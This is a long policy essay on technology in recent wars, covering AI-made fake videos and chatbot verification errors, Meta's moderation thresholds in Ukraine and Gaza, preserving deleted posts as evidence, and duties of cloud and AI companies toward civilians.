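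In June 2025, during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. In 2026 The New York Times reportedly found more than a hundred AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks of the new war. Global Times' *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026) reports that the White House posted AI-generated videos, some of which combined footage of American airstrikes with popular video effects. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in embarrassing Washington. Such videos also trivialise a war more than they deceive people about it, unlike fabricated footage of a strike on a real city.

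Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real, often by tagging Grok, the chatbot built into X, beneath the post. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab studied Grok's answers during the 2025 war. When users asked about an AI-made video of a destroyed airport, Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, in some cases within the same minute. Different answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and it may rely on what other people have posted about a video. If thousands of users have shared a fake as real, the chatbot may repeat their mistake.

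Chatbots have also misidentified real images. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. According to press reports, when users asked about a genuine photograph of graves dug for the victims, Google's Gemini placed it in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake and Grok placed it in Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. People could cite either answer to deny the deaths.

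Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, see this as the greater danger, because every side can use AI to replace documented events with "permanent doubt". They seem to be right about Minab. A fake missile video usually loses its effect once someone traces it, but the suspicion that any image might be fake remains and helps whoever has something to hide. Watermarks, hidden signals that some AI companies put in the images their models generate, can show that an image came from a particular company's model, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a photograph is real.

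X responded to the fakes by changing its payment rules. It shares revenue with popular users according to how much engagement their posts get, so a fake battle video could earn its creator money. In March 2026 it reportedly said that anyone who posted an AI-made video of an armed conflict without disclosing it would lose this income for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. The penalty matters to people who post fakes for money, because an account needs millions of views to qualify for payments. It gives government propagandists no reason to stop. It also doesn't lower the video's ranking score, and it doesn't cover old footage or video game clips that people pass off as new fighting.

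X has used stronger measures in other cases. Kikar HaShabbat, an Israeli news site, reported that in July 2026 X suspended the accounts of Tasnim over an AI-made video about where to kill Melania Trump. Tasnim is the Iranian news agency that had published the list of American technology sites in the Gulf. An open threat like that video is much easier to recognise than a convincing fake of a missile strike.

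## Posts removed in wartime: Meta in Ukraine and Gaza

Most wartime posts are harder to judge than an open death threat like Tasnim's on X, and on Facebook and Instagram software usually screens them first. Meta has said that its automated tools find more than 90 per cent of the posts it counts as breaking its rules before anyone reports them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). The company adjusted its moderation for both wars, allowing more violent speech in Ukraine and removing more posts about Gaza.

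### From score to takedown

A classifier is a program trained on posts that people have already judged. It scores each new post by roughly how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as the ban on hate speech. Meta's software removes posts that score above a threshold set by the company. The author can appeal, and a human reviewer may then look at the post, but sometimes the software rejects the appeal too.

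When Meta's staff decide that a video breaks the rules, they can also add it to a Media Matching Service bank, and software then removes every matching video. A removal normally adds a strike to the author's account. People who accumulate strikes can lose features such as live video and, eventually, their accounts.

Lowering a threshold removes more posts that break the rules, but also more that don't. Suppose people post 10,000 comments in a day, of which 1,000 break the rules. One classifier was trained on many comments in the same dialect, and a weaker one on very few. The table gives invented figures for what each would remove.

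| Threshold | Good classifier: violating | Good classifier: permitted | Weak classifier: violating | Weak classifier: permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 500 | 50 | 350 | 150 |
| 40 | 800 | 400 | 600 | 900 |
| 25 | 900 | 650 | 750 | 1,900 |

With the good classifier, lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 catches 300 more violating comments and wrongly removes 350 more permitted ones. Lowering it again to 25 catches only 100 more violating comments and wrongly removes another 250 permitted ones. The share of removals that are mistakes rises from 9 per cent at 80 to 33 per cent at 40 and 42 per cent at 25.

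Even with its threshold at 25, the weak classifier catches fewer violating comments than the good one does at 40, and it wrongly removes almost five times as many comments. A manager who sees only that abuse keeps appearing may therefore lower the threshold most for people whose dialect the software handles worst.

Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that Meta hired to review how it moderated posts during the fighting of May 2021, found that the company had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, which is less common than others. The classifier had also been trained on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom may not have understood the dialect, so it probably repeated their mistakes.

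Without a Hebrew classifier, software won't wrongly delete Hebrew comments, but abusive ones stay up until somebody reports them or a moderator finds them. Meta said in September 2023 that it had met its goal of building Hebrew classifiers. Soon after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta admitted internally that it was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data, according to the Middle East Institute.

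### "Death to the Russian invaders"

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Reuters reported on emails in which Meta told its moderators to allow posts they would normally remove. Users in some countries could call for violence against Russians and Russian soldiers in the context of the invasion. Meta also allowed some posts calling for the death of Vladimir Putin or Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, according to the Inquirer's *Facebook to allow Ukraine war posts urging violence against Russians* (2022).

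Meta said it was temporarily allowing phrases such as "death to the Russian invaders" but would still not allow credible calls for violence against Russian civilians, according to Firstpost's *Facebook temporarily eases policy on violent speech against Russian invaders* (2022). The Columbia Journalism Review's *War in Ukraine is the latest platform moderation challenge* reported that a few days later Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, limited the exception to users in Ukraine posting about the invasion and no longer allowed calls for the death of either president.

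The narrow version is easy to defend. A Ukrainian who calls for killing the soldiers attacking her town is calling for something the law of war allows her army to do, and deleting her post would silence someone under attack. The first version also covered countries such as Armenia, where someone calling for violence against "Russians" might mean their Russian neighbours. Software can check which country an account is in, but it can't reliably tell whether the writer means soldiers or neighbours.

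Russia, which had already blocked Facebook, now blocked Instagram too, citing the exception. Later that month, a Moscow court banned both services as "extremist". Tech Policy Press' *Meta Meets the Reality of War* argued that public distrust of Western platforms helped cast the policy "in the most sinister light possible". Meta had made this easier by letting the public learn of the change from leaked emails.

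### A lower threshold for Palestinians

After the Hamas attack, comments on Instagram from the region increased five- to tenfold. Meta lowered the threshold for hostile comments there from 80 per cent to 40, according to *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Ynetnews' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. This worked well enough in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but abusive comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold to 25 per cent only there.

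Employees objected in an internal forum for Muslim staff. One wrote that the company's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", according to Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz's Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023).

A Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. A weak classifier would also need a lower threshold, even if Palestinians broke the rules no more often than anyone else, and the Journal reported that Meta's tools had struggled with the Palestinian dialect. Both explanations may be true, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

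Meta also tried to treat places equally by leaving a similar amount of abuse online in each. It could instead have tried to give every user the same chance of losing a permitted comment. If its software is less accurate in one dialect, Meta generally can't do both. In October 2023 it chose the first goal, and Palestinians lost more of their permitted comments than they would have under the second.

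Meta would still have removed some posts under a different threshold. Its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals banned praise and "substantive support" of Hamas, and required moderators to remove a post if its author's intention was unclear. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its health ministry. Instagram took down a repost from the Turkish broadcaster TRT's Arabic service, in which the ministry said that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. Human Rights Watch, which documented the removal, thinks the ministry's link to Hamas was probably the reason.

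Governments can also ask Meta to remove posts for breaking Meta's rules, without going to court. By mid-November 2023 Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, had reportedly sent 9,500 requests about the war to social media companies, almost 60 per cent of them to Meta. The companies reportedly complied with 94 per cent. These removals apply worldwide, and Meta doesn't tell users when a government was behind them. The high compliance rate may mean that most of the posts broke the rules, but outsiders can't check this.

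### The hostage and the hospital

The Oversight Board announced its first fast-track cases on 7 December 2023 and decided them in 12 days instead of the usual 90, according to PBS's *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*.

One video showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike on 7 October. An Israeli supporter posted it on Facebook about a week later, urging people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta's rules banned all footage showing visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, even if people shared it to condemn the attack. Meta had added this video to a bank of content that software checks posts against, so the software removed the post.

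The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* accepts that Meta was right at first to remove videos of the hostages. Hamas was using such footage to threaten and humiliate, and the Geneva Conventions protect hostages from public curiosity. But families soon began sharing the videos to ask for help, and the Israeli government used them to answer people who denied the October 7 attack had happened.

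Meta responded slowly and in stages. Around 20 October it began to allow hostage videos with a warning screen, but only from accounts in its cross-check programme, which guarantees certain users extra human review. On 16 November it extended this to all accounts, but only for posts made after that date. It told the public on 5 December. For almost four weeks, accounts in the programme could therefore post videos that Meta would remove from the page of a hostage's relative who was not in it. Meta said it didn't have enough reviewers to go faster, which is a reason for the delay but not for keeping the new rule secret.

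The other video, posted on Instagram in the second week of November, showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. A classifier flagged it as breaking the rule against showing internal organs, and Instagram removed it. When the author appealed, software rejected the appeal because the same classifier was highly confident. People at Meta reviewed the video after the board chose the case, and they could not establish that it showed any organs. They also concluded that even if organs were visible, the video should have stayed up with a warning screen because the author was raising awareness of the war.

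Meta had restored both videos by the time the board ruled. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* attributes the error to too little human oversight and says that the lowered thresholds may have made it more likely. Meta had lowered the thresholds for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and harassment, and had not raised them again by 11 December. It did not give strikes to users whose posts were removed by its matching banks, which spared them some of the penalties for posting banned footage.

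The board also criticised Meta for keeping both videos out of its recommendations after restoring them. A warning screen lets adults choose whether to watch a video, but most people will never get that choice if Meta doesn't recommend the video to them.

### Counting the mistakes

Two rulings are too few to show how often Meta was wrong. BSR had better access than anyone else outside the company. Between September 2021 and April 2022 it interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the fighting, and examined internal enforcement data and individual cases from May 2021. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. During the crisis, its caseload rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

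An employee of a contractor mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list while copying names from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, a Palestinian armed group. Instagram users who searched for the hashtag then found nothing. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier.

BSR found no evidence that anyone at Meta meant to harm Palestinians, but it did find several cases of what it called unintentional bias. Its conclusion about unequal removals has weaknesses. BSR published no error rates because it considered the data too poor to release, and nobody knew what share of posts in each language broke the rules. Counting errors per user also ignores how much each person posts. Palestinians under bombardment probably posted more about violence than usual, so they could have lost more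 posts even if the software was equally accurate in each language. But the missing Hebrew classifier makes unequal enforcement likely regardless of those figures.

Human Rights Watch had no internal data from Meta, so in October 2023 it asked the public for examples, whatever the viewpoint. It posted the request in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, and in Hebrew on X. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. Its researchers discarded reports that lacked enough evidence, had nothing to do with Israel or Palestine, or involved posts that might incite violence or discrimination. They also added some public cases. The final set had 1,050 cases, of which 1,049 concerned peaceful support for Palestinians and one support for Israel.

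The ratio of 1,049 to one is weak evidence of how Meta treated the two sides. People choose whether to answer such a request, and those who follow a human rights organisation that often criticises Israel are more likely to see and trust it. Human Rights Watch warns that the cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. It also couldn't estimate an error rate, because it didn't know how many posts about the war Meta had handled or how many Meta had rightly removed.

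The sample also provides almost no evidence about how Meta's classifiers handle Palestinian Arabic. Only 27 of the reports were in languages other than English, and those included reports in Danish, Dutch, French, German and Swedish.

The sample is much better evidence that certain mistakes kept happening. Instagram and Facebook repeatedly treated comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam. Meta removed several users' posts of a photograph of a dead father holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed, under its rule against nudity. In more than 300 cases, people showed that they could not appeal because the button was missing or did nothing. Bias in the sample can't explain the broken buttons, though the sample can't show how common they were. The removals also included the slogan "From the river to the sea", which some people hear as a call for Palestinian freedom and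 others as a call to destroy Israel. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (September 2024) found that three posts using the slogan broke none of Meta's rules.

Meta replied that "the implication that we deliberately and systemically suppress a particular voice is false", Duffy reports in *Human rights group accuses Meta of restricting pro-Palestine speech*. It admitted making errors but said that 1,000 examples, out of an enormous number of posts, did not prove systemic censorship. Duffy adds that Human Rights Watch published no screenshots and few details of individual posts, which makes its judgements hard to check.

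Meta is right about the numbers. Its denial of deliberate suppression also agrees with BSR, but it doesn't address the charge that Meta's rules and software produce unequal results unintentionally. Meta could test this by publishing its error rates for each language, though it may not have had them all. Leaked documents showed no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew enforcement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, which reproduces parts of a Guardian report. Meta said it had other ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

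### When a deleted post is evidence

A video that breaks a platform's rules on graphic violence may also record a war crime. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over killings shown in videos on social media. If a platform deletes such a video, investigators may lose the only record of what happened, particularly in places like Gaza, which few foreign journalists could enter.

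Volunteers and non-governmental organisations try to save copies of posts before platforms remove them. The Syrian Archive, for example, downloads videos of the war in Syria, notes where and when it found them, and computes a hash of each file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. A court can later use the hash to check that nobody has edited the copy. But archivists can save only the posts they find before removal, and a classifier may delete a video within seconds. Archivists also can't see private records that help to identify a witness, such as who owned the account and where they logged in.

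Meta holds those records, but it told its Oversight Board that it keeps posts that break its rules for only one year. If the hospital video had stayed down, Meta could have deleted its copy in November 2024, the month the International Criminal Court issued its first arrest warrants over the war in Gaza. BSR had recommended in 2022 that Meta find a way to store content that might help victims in later proceedings. The board urged Meta to keep possible evidence of atrocities for longer, and reported that Meta had agreed to write a protocol for preserving such material and sharing it with "competent authorities".

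Keeping removed posts for longer is simpler than deciding who should have access to them. A prosecutor in a country at war could use them to find the person who filmed its soldiers. Human Rights Watch wants independent researchers and investigators to have access too, with protection for users' privacy. Longer storage would help nobody if Meta gave the files to the wrong government or refused everyone.

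A warning screen avoids part of the problem because the video stays public and archivists can still copy it, but people can also still see the dead. Meta removes images of a violent death if a relative asks, and it could keep a private copy for investigators when it does.

### Looser rules since 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed how it moderates posts for all its users. Its software must now generally be much more confident that a post breaks the rules before removing it, according to Meta's *Human rights report* (2026). Automated searches concentrate on illegal and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta waits for users to report a post. It also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, allowing more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender.

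In the invented example, raising the weak classifier's threshold from 25 back to 80 would save 1,750 permitted comments from removal and leave up 400 more that break the rules. Palestinians whose posts the software misclassifies should benefit from such a change, but they may benefit less than other users. Terrorism remains on the list of severe violations, so software will presumably continue to search for posts about Hamas.

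Relying on users' reports is riskier where Meta responds to them slowly, as it did when Abrham Meareg reported the posts about his father in Ethiopia. Meta says that in conflicts it may search for hateful conduct without waiting for reports, as it did in Libya. How well this protects people depends largely on how early Meta recognises a crisis and whether its classifiers work in the local language.

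Meta has made some progress on language. Since November 2024 it has used a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect, according to Meta (2025). In the same document, its final update on the BSR review, Meta counts 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already carrying out before the review. Civil society groups had told the company in October 2024 that its follow-up was insufficient, in a letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

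Meta has dropped the recommendation to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. In 2021 it promised to publish figures on content it removes under its own rules at governments' request. In December 2025 it said it was still building the systems to count these removals.

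## What operators and model makers should owe

Meta could drop a recommendation about tracking hate speech because no law required the company to follow it. Most demands on technology companies in wartime have the same weakness, because binding duties fall mainly on states and individuals, while the standards for companies are voluntary.

### What the law already requires

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires defenders, as far as feasible, to move civilians under their control away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Lawyers call these passive precautions, and a similar customary rule binds states outside the treaty. Klonowska and Schmitt explained in Just Security that the rule applies to armies that share data centres with civilians.

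"Feasible" gives armies wide discretion, because a state may consider the success of its own operations. Klonowska and Schmitt report Israel's argument that big technology companies provide computing power and storage that state-owned data centres alone could not. If so, sharing a commercial cloud may be lawful even though it endangers other customers.

The rule also fits the cloud badly because it covers civilians under a belligerent's own control. If the American military ran AI models beside a hospital's records in Abu Dhabi, the civilians at risk would be under Emirati control. UNIDIR asks whether the state that hosts a data centre or the one that benefits from it should take the precautions, and the law is unsettled. Waiting until a war to settle the question would be too late for many civilians. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about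 where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk once fighting starts.

According to Greipl and colleagues, international humanitarian law binds company staff but generally not the companies themselves, although states must try to prevent violations by companies under their authority. Sari and Evans point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that industry has no duty to ensure that its products comply with that law.

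### Liability for helping

Individuals can go to prison for helping others commit war crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied the gas used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. It acquitted the firm's gassing technician, who had no influence over the supply. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq the raw material for mustard gas.

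Van Anraat's product had an obvious use in that setting, whereas cloud storage has thousands of uses. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that the helper knew about the crime and contributed substantially to it. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter and requires that the person helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Press reports and legal warnings can establish what a Microsoft executive knew, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the executive wanted Palestinians to come to harm. The court also cannot try companies.

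Victims have lost one of their main routes to American courts. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, accused Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, of building surveillance technology that helped China find and arrest them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute, so nobody can use it to sue a company for aiding such violations. The vote was 6–3, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*. The justices also held, 8–1, that a 1991 law on torture covers only those who subject someone to torture, not those who assist.

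The majority reasoned that Congress should weigh how such suits affect foreign policy. That is a fair argument for letting Congress write the rule, but Congress has not written it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling leaves victims little or no chance of redress against American companies complicit in grave crimes, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe*.

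After the ruling, a Palestinian who wants damages from Microsoft in an American federal court needs some other law to sue under. The ruling does not make aiding a war crime legal, and it has no effect on courts elsewhere. The Ethiopian petitioners had already sued Meta in Kenya, and the complaints against Microsoft in Ireland and the Netherlands rely on data protection law.

### Heightened due diligence

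Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should identify and address harm, check whether its response worked, and report on it. What it owes the victims depends on its role in the harm. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should stop and help put things right. If the harm is only linked to its services through a customer, it should use its influence over that customer and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

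According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft engineers helped build a customised area of Azure for the Israeli army's Unit 8200, which looks like contributing. Selling the same army a standard email package would normally be only a link.

In a war, the company should also consider how its business affects the conflict, for instance by giving one side a new capability. Similarly, Brookings argues that the location, ownership, workloads and host country of AI data centres abroad create risks that companies overlook in ordinary commercial decisions.

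Facebook's record in Ethiopia shows the limits of this approach. Its staff had warned that the danger was high and the company unprepared, so another assessment would have told managers what they already knew. Managers needed a stronger reason to spend money on the problem than a voluntary standard gave them. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence will make parts of the process compulsory for very large companies, but it largely leaves out what customers do with the services they buy.

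UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are drafting a voluntary framework for companies that sell military AI. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) proposes something like the Montreux Document, a 2008 text in which states set out how existing law applies to private military companies. That document gave governments a common list of good practices to put into contracts and national laws, without creating new obligations. A similar text on cloud companies could settle who should take precautions in a case like the hypothetical one in Abu Dhabi.

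### Separate machines for armies

Almost everyone who has written about the problem recommends separating military and civilian hosting. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (*From hackers to tech companies*, 2025) ask companies to do this as far as feasible, and SMEX wants a "clear firewall" between the two uses. The proposals differ in what they would separate.

Greipl and colleagues discuss digital segregation, in which military and civilian customers use different servers or networks. This can stop a cyberattack on the army from spreading to a hospital, but it doesn't protect civilian servers from a drone strike if they are in the same hall as the military ones. Protecting them from bombs requires a separate building, preferably with its own power and cooling. Buzatu would accept strict compartments where full separation is not possible, and would apply the same rule to AI models and the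 software that distributes work among machines.

The usual example of separating military from civilian systems is South Korea's defence data centre. North Korea's 2017 cyberattack on it did not affect civilian data or services, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. Because the attack was digital, it is better evidence for separate networks than for separate buildings.

The main objection to separating military from civilian systems is cost. Suppose an air force needs 40 racks during an offensive but only 10 on an ordinary day. In a shared cloud, other customers can use the remaining 30 on ordinary days. In its own building, the air force must always pay for all 40, four times what it ordinarily needs. Greipl and colleagues expect that companies may resist for this reason, and say that some networks cannot be separated at all.

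Separating military from civilian computing would barely slow it. A building 10 km away adds about a tenth of a millisecond to a round trip through fibre, which would matter to hardly any military program. An army could also keep using a commercial supplier's technology. Amazon makes self-contained data centres that the Pentagon can place where it needs them, and The Intercept reports that Amazon and Microsoft already run cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon. Smaller armies may be unable to afford that, but they could start by moving the work that would make a building a target, such as choosing what to strike, and leave military hospitals' records where they are.

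*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that an enemy like Iran or Russia is unlikely to care about the line between industry and combatants. That is a good reason not to rely on separation alone. But separating military and civilian sites still reduces the harm when an enemy attacks only the military site, and makes an attack on the civilian one harder to excuse.

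Separating military from civilian hosting might have changed little for Amazon's buildings in the Gulf or for the Yandex sites, since nobody has shown that an army was using them. Separate hosting protects an army's neighbours from attack, but not the people the army is watching. Unit 8200 already had a separate area of Azure in the Netherlands and used it to store the phone calls.

### Telling customers about the neighbours

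Horowitz, writing in Just Security, advises cloud companies to warn civilian customers. A company could do this by stating in the contract that a region hosts, or may host, work for the armed forces of a state at war. A hospital could then choose another region or pay for an extra backup.

A notice that named buildings would give the enemy a list of targets, and defence contracts would probably forbid it. A notice for a whole region would reveal less. If one of the region's nine data centres does military work, an attacker who knows nothing else has a one-in-nine chance of picking the right building, so the presumption of civilian status still protects each of them. There is a real risk that an enemy that ignores the law would bomb all nine, but Iran struck Amazon's buildings without any such notice, apparently because of the company's known ties to the Pentagon.

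Companies could also tell the warring sides, or the public, where they do no military work. If the Gulf sites did none, Amazon could have said so before March. Iran might not have believed it, but the statement would have made it harder to claim that the sites' role was unclear. Such statements would be more credible if an outside auditor checked them. But declaring most buildings free of military work would draw attention to the rest.

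A data centre operator may not know enough about who uses its site to promise anything. SMEX points out that many Gulf data centres rent space, power and connections to companies that bring their own servers. The operator may know these tenants but not their customers, and a tenant may know nothing about the tenant next to it. Transparency would therefore require a clause in every lease as well as in the cloud contract.

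Horowitz also suggests that companies tell belligerents which civilian services depend on a site near a military objective, because attackers must take that information into account. Yandex could have told Ukraine that glucose monitors relied on its servers. This would have made the danger foreseeable, so Ukraine would have had to weigh it. But a belligerent that wants to hurt civilians could use the same information to choose targets.

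A much simpler warning, telling customers where their data was and whether another copy existed, would probably have helped more people. Many companies that lost service in March did not know that their work ran through the Gulf, and some of Yandex's customers had never arranged backups. They needed that information regardless of who else was using the building.

### Civilian copies abroad

The most effective protection against losing records is a copy outside the war zone. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends that governments spread data centres geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure. Some countries are considering smaller, scattered sites instead of giant ones, according to *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures*, a blog post about Rina Chandran's reporting for the news site Rest of World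 on "data embassies".

A data embassy is a server site that a friendly country agrees to host and treat somewhat like a diplomatic mission. Estonia feared losing its registers in an invasion, and in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to put one there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. This addresses the main reason for data residency laws, which is that data stored abroad normally comes under another country's police and courts.

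Distant copies lag slightly behind the original, because a bank can't wait for a data center on another continent to confirm each record. If the copy is 30 seconds behind and the bank handles 200 payments a second, the bank could lose up to 6,000 payments in a strike. It can reconstruct many of them from other banks' records, and losing the rest is far better than losing every account.

A tested copy of the data abroad would have prevented most of the permanent losses in Bahrain, the Emirates and Russia. Regulators could have made this easier by writing a wartime exception into their data residency laws, provided that customers encrypted the copy and kept the keys at home. A copy abroad would not have reconnected the households in Kyiv that lost their internet, and if Iran cut the cables in the Gulf, a Bahraini bank might be unable to reach its copy in Frankfurt.

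A copy abroad also exposes its owner to other governments' decisions. Nayara's data was safe from bombing, but Nayara could not open it. Customers can reduce this risk by choosing a host country and a company that are unlikely to face the same political pressure, or by keeping a second copy on their own equipment. UNIDIR warns that military work in neutral countries could lead a belligerent to attack there, so armies' data should stay out of these arrangements.

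### A digital red cross

A red cross or red crescent on a hospital roof shows pilots that the law protects the building, but hackers cannot see it. The ICRC wants an equivalent for servers and networks so that cyber operations spare them, as set out in its *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026).

The ICRC chose a design called ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. A protected hospital would mark its systems with a cryptographic certificate, a digital statement that others can check but cannot forge. An attacker's software would look for the certificate before doing damage. The design lets the software look without revealing that an attack is coming, since otherwise no army would check.

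The emblem could also attract criminals or hostile armies to the systems it is meant to protect, or be misused to disguise military systems. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust*, a report of a conference session, describes two safeguards. A hospital could remove the emblem when displaying it became dangerous, and public monitoring of certificates would help expose unauthorised ones.

According to the same report, 196 states have supported the project through international resolutions, and more than 160 technology companies have done so through the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry agreement. In the Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, the companies also promise not to "assist or enable" any government to violate humanitarian law through cyberattacks or other means against civilians.

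The digital emblem is years away from routine use. Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), *Digital Emblems*, shows that the engineers drafting the internet standard were still listing its requirements in July 2026. A technical report by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is due in January 2028, according to the work programme entry *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States will also have to define the emblem in humanitarian law, the ICRC's Laurent Gisel told Swissinfo. They did something similar in 1977, when they added a flashing blue light for medical aircraft because nobody could see a painted cross at night.

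The emblem would not have changed the outcome of any of the eight cases. It marks a computer system rather than a building, and it covers medical and humanitarian services, so it would not protect banks or taxi apps. If a hospital's systems share a data hall with an air force's, the attacker's planners might learn from the certificate that patients depend on something inside, but they would still have to find out which building it was in.

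### Publishing wartime rules

Meta's wartime exceptions did some of their damage because users learned of them late or from leaks. A platform could publish each temporary rule on the day it takes effect, with the places it covers, the reason for it and the date it expires unless renewed. The Oversight Board's complaints about Meta suggest a similar approach.

If Meta had done this in 2022, it would probably have noticed before publication that its exception for violent speech applied well beyond Ukraine. In 2023, hostages' relatives would have known that Meta allowed other pages to show a video it was removing from theirs. Disclosing that Meta had lowered its threshold for removing Palestinian comments, along with the error rate in each language, would have let outsiders challenge the decision. It would also have helped abusers much less than publishing the exact threshold, which might have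 helped them stay just below it.

Published rules would have done little for Meareg Amare, because Facebook already banned threats and incitement but too few people could read and act on the reports. For countries at high risk, a wartime rule should therefore include staffing commitments, such as the number of reviewers working in each language and how quickly they will answer a report that names a person in danger.

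Publishing usage policies has been a weak safeguard for AI models because companies can rewrite them. Buzatu notes that OpenAI deleted its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 while keeping narrower limits. Companies should at least notify customers, staff and the public of such changes. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, both sides knew precisely what the restrictions were but disagreed about them.

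Rules that require a human decision also need to be specific. American forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours with the help of AI. Buzatu halves that figure to be cautious and allows 15 to 30 minutes to review each recommendation. Five hundred reviews would take 125 to 250 hours, or 16 to 32 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting lawyers and commanders. She acknowledges that the military may have had such a team. But a contract that requires only "a human in the loop" would also allow a single tired officer to approve every recommendation with little review.

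Her remedy is to define what the review requires. The officer needs to see the basis for a recommendation and how uncertain it is, have time to weigh the expected advantage and civilian harm, and be able to refuse. A record should show who reviewed what. A model maker could write these conditions into its contract, but it couldn't see whether a classified user was meeting them. An inspector with a security clearance could check this without interfering in any operation. Buzatu rightly wants such contracts to supplement public law, because a government can choose a supplier with weaker terms.

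### Notice before service ends

Under the Guiding Principles, a company considering ending a relationship should first assess the harm that leaving would do. The 2022 guide to heightened due diligence from the UN Development Programme and the UN's working group on business and human rights applies this to wars and recommends that companies plan their exit in advance. Cloud companies could plan to end service in stages. The customer would get a warning and a reason, then lose the ability to add or process data, but could still download its records for a fixed period.

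This would have helped Nayara, which complained that it could not reach its own data. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor could also have collected his email before losing the address, if the sanctions rules allowed it. Companies can't grant that permission themselves, but American officials already issue temporary licences for winding down business and could add a standing one for retrieving data.

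Advance notice can also give an abusive customer time to move its data. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. If there is credible evidence of continuing abuse, the contract should let the company freeze the data first and hear the customer's case quickly afterwards. A freeze would stop the customer from using or moving the data and preserve possible evidence. An intelligence service would fight such a clause, so companies would have to insist on it before signing.

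Withdrawing a service may harm civilians even with notice. A hospital can't replace its record system in a month, and Ukrainian cities rely on interceptor drones that use Starshield. The length of notice should depend on who would suffer, so a company could end a surveillance project in a day but give a hospital a year. For weapons, a short warning is often the most useful. Ukrainian crews needed to know before take-off that their drones would stop working above a certain speed, and SpaceX or the Pentagon could have told them privately, without telling Russia.

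### The question of mandate

All these proposals give companies more say in how armies fight, and nobody elected them. That objection is strongest when a company judges the war itself. Musk had no public mandate to decide whether a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet was too dangerous, however good his judgement.

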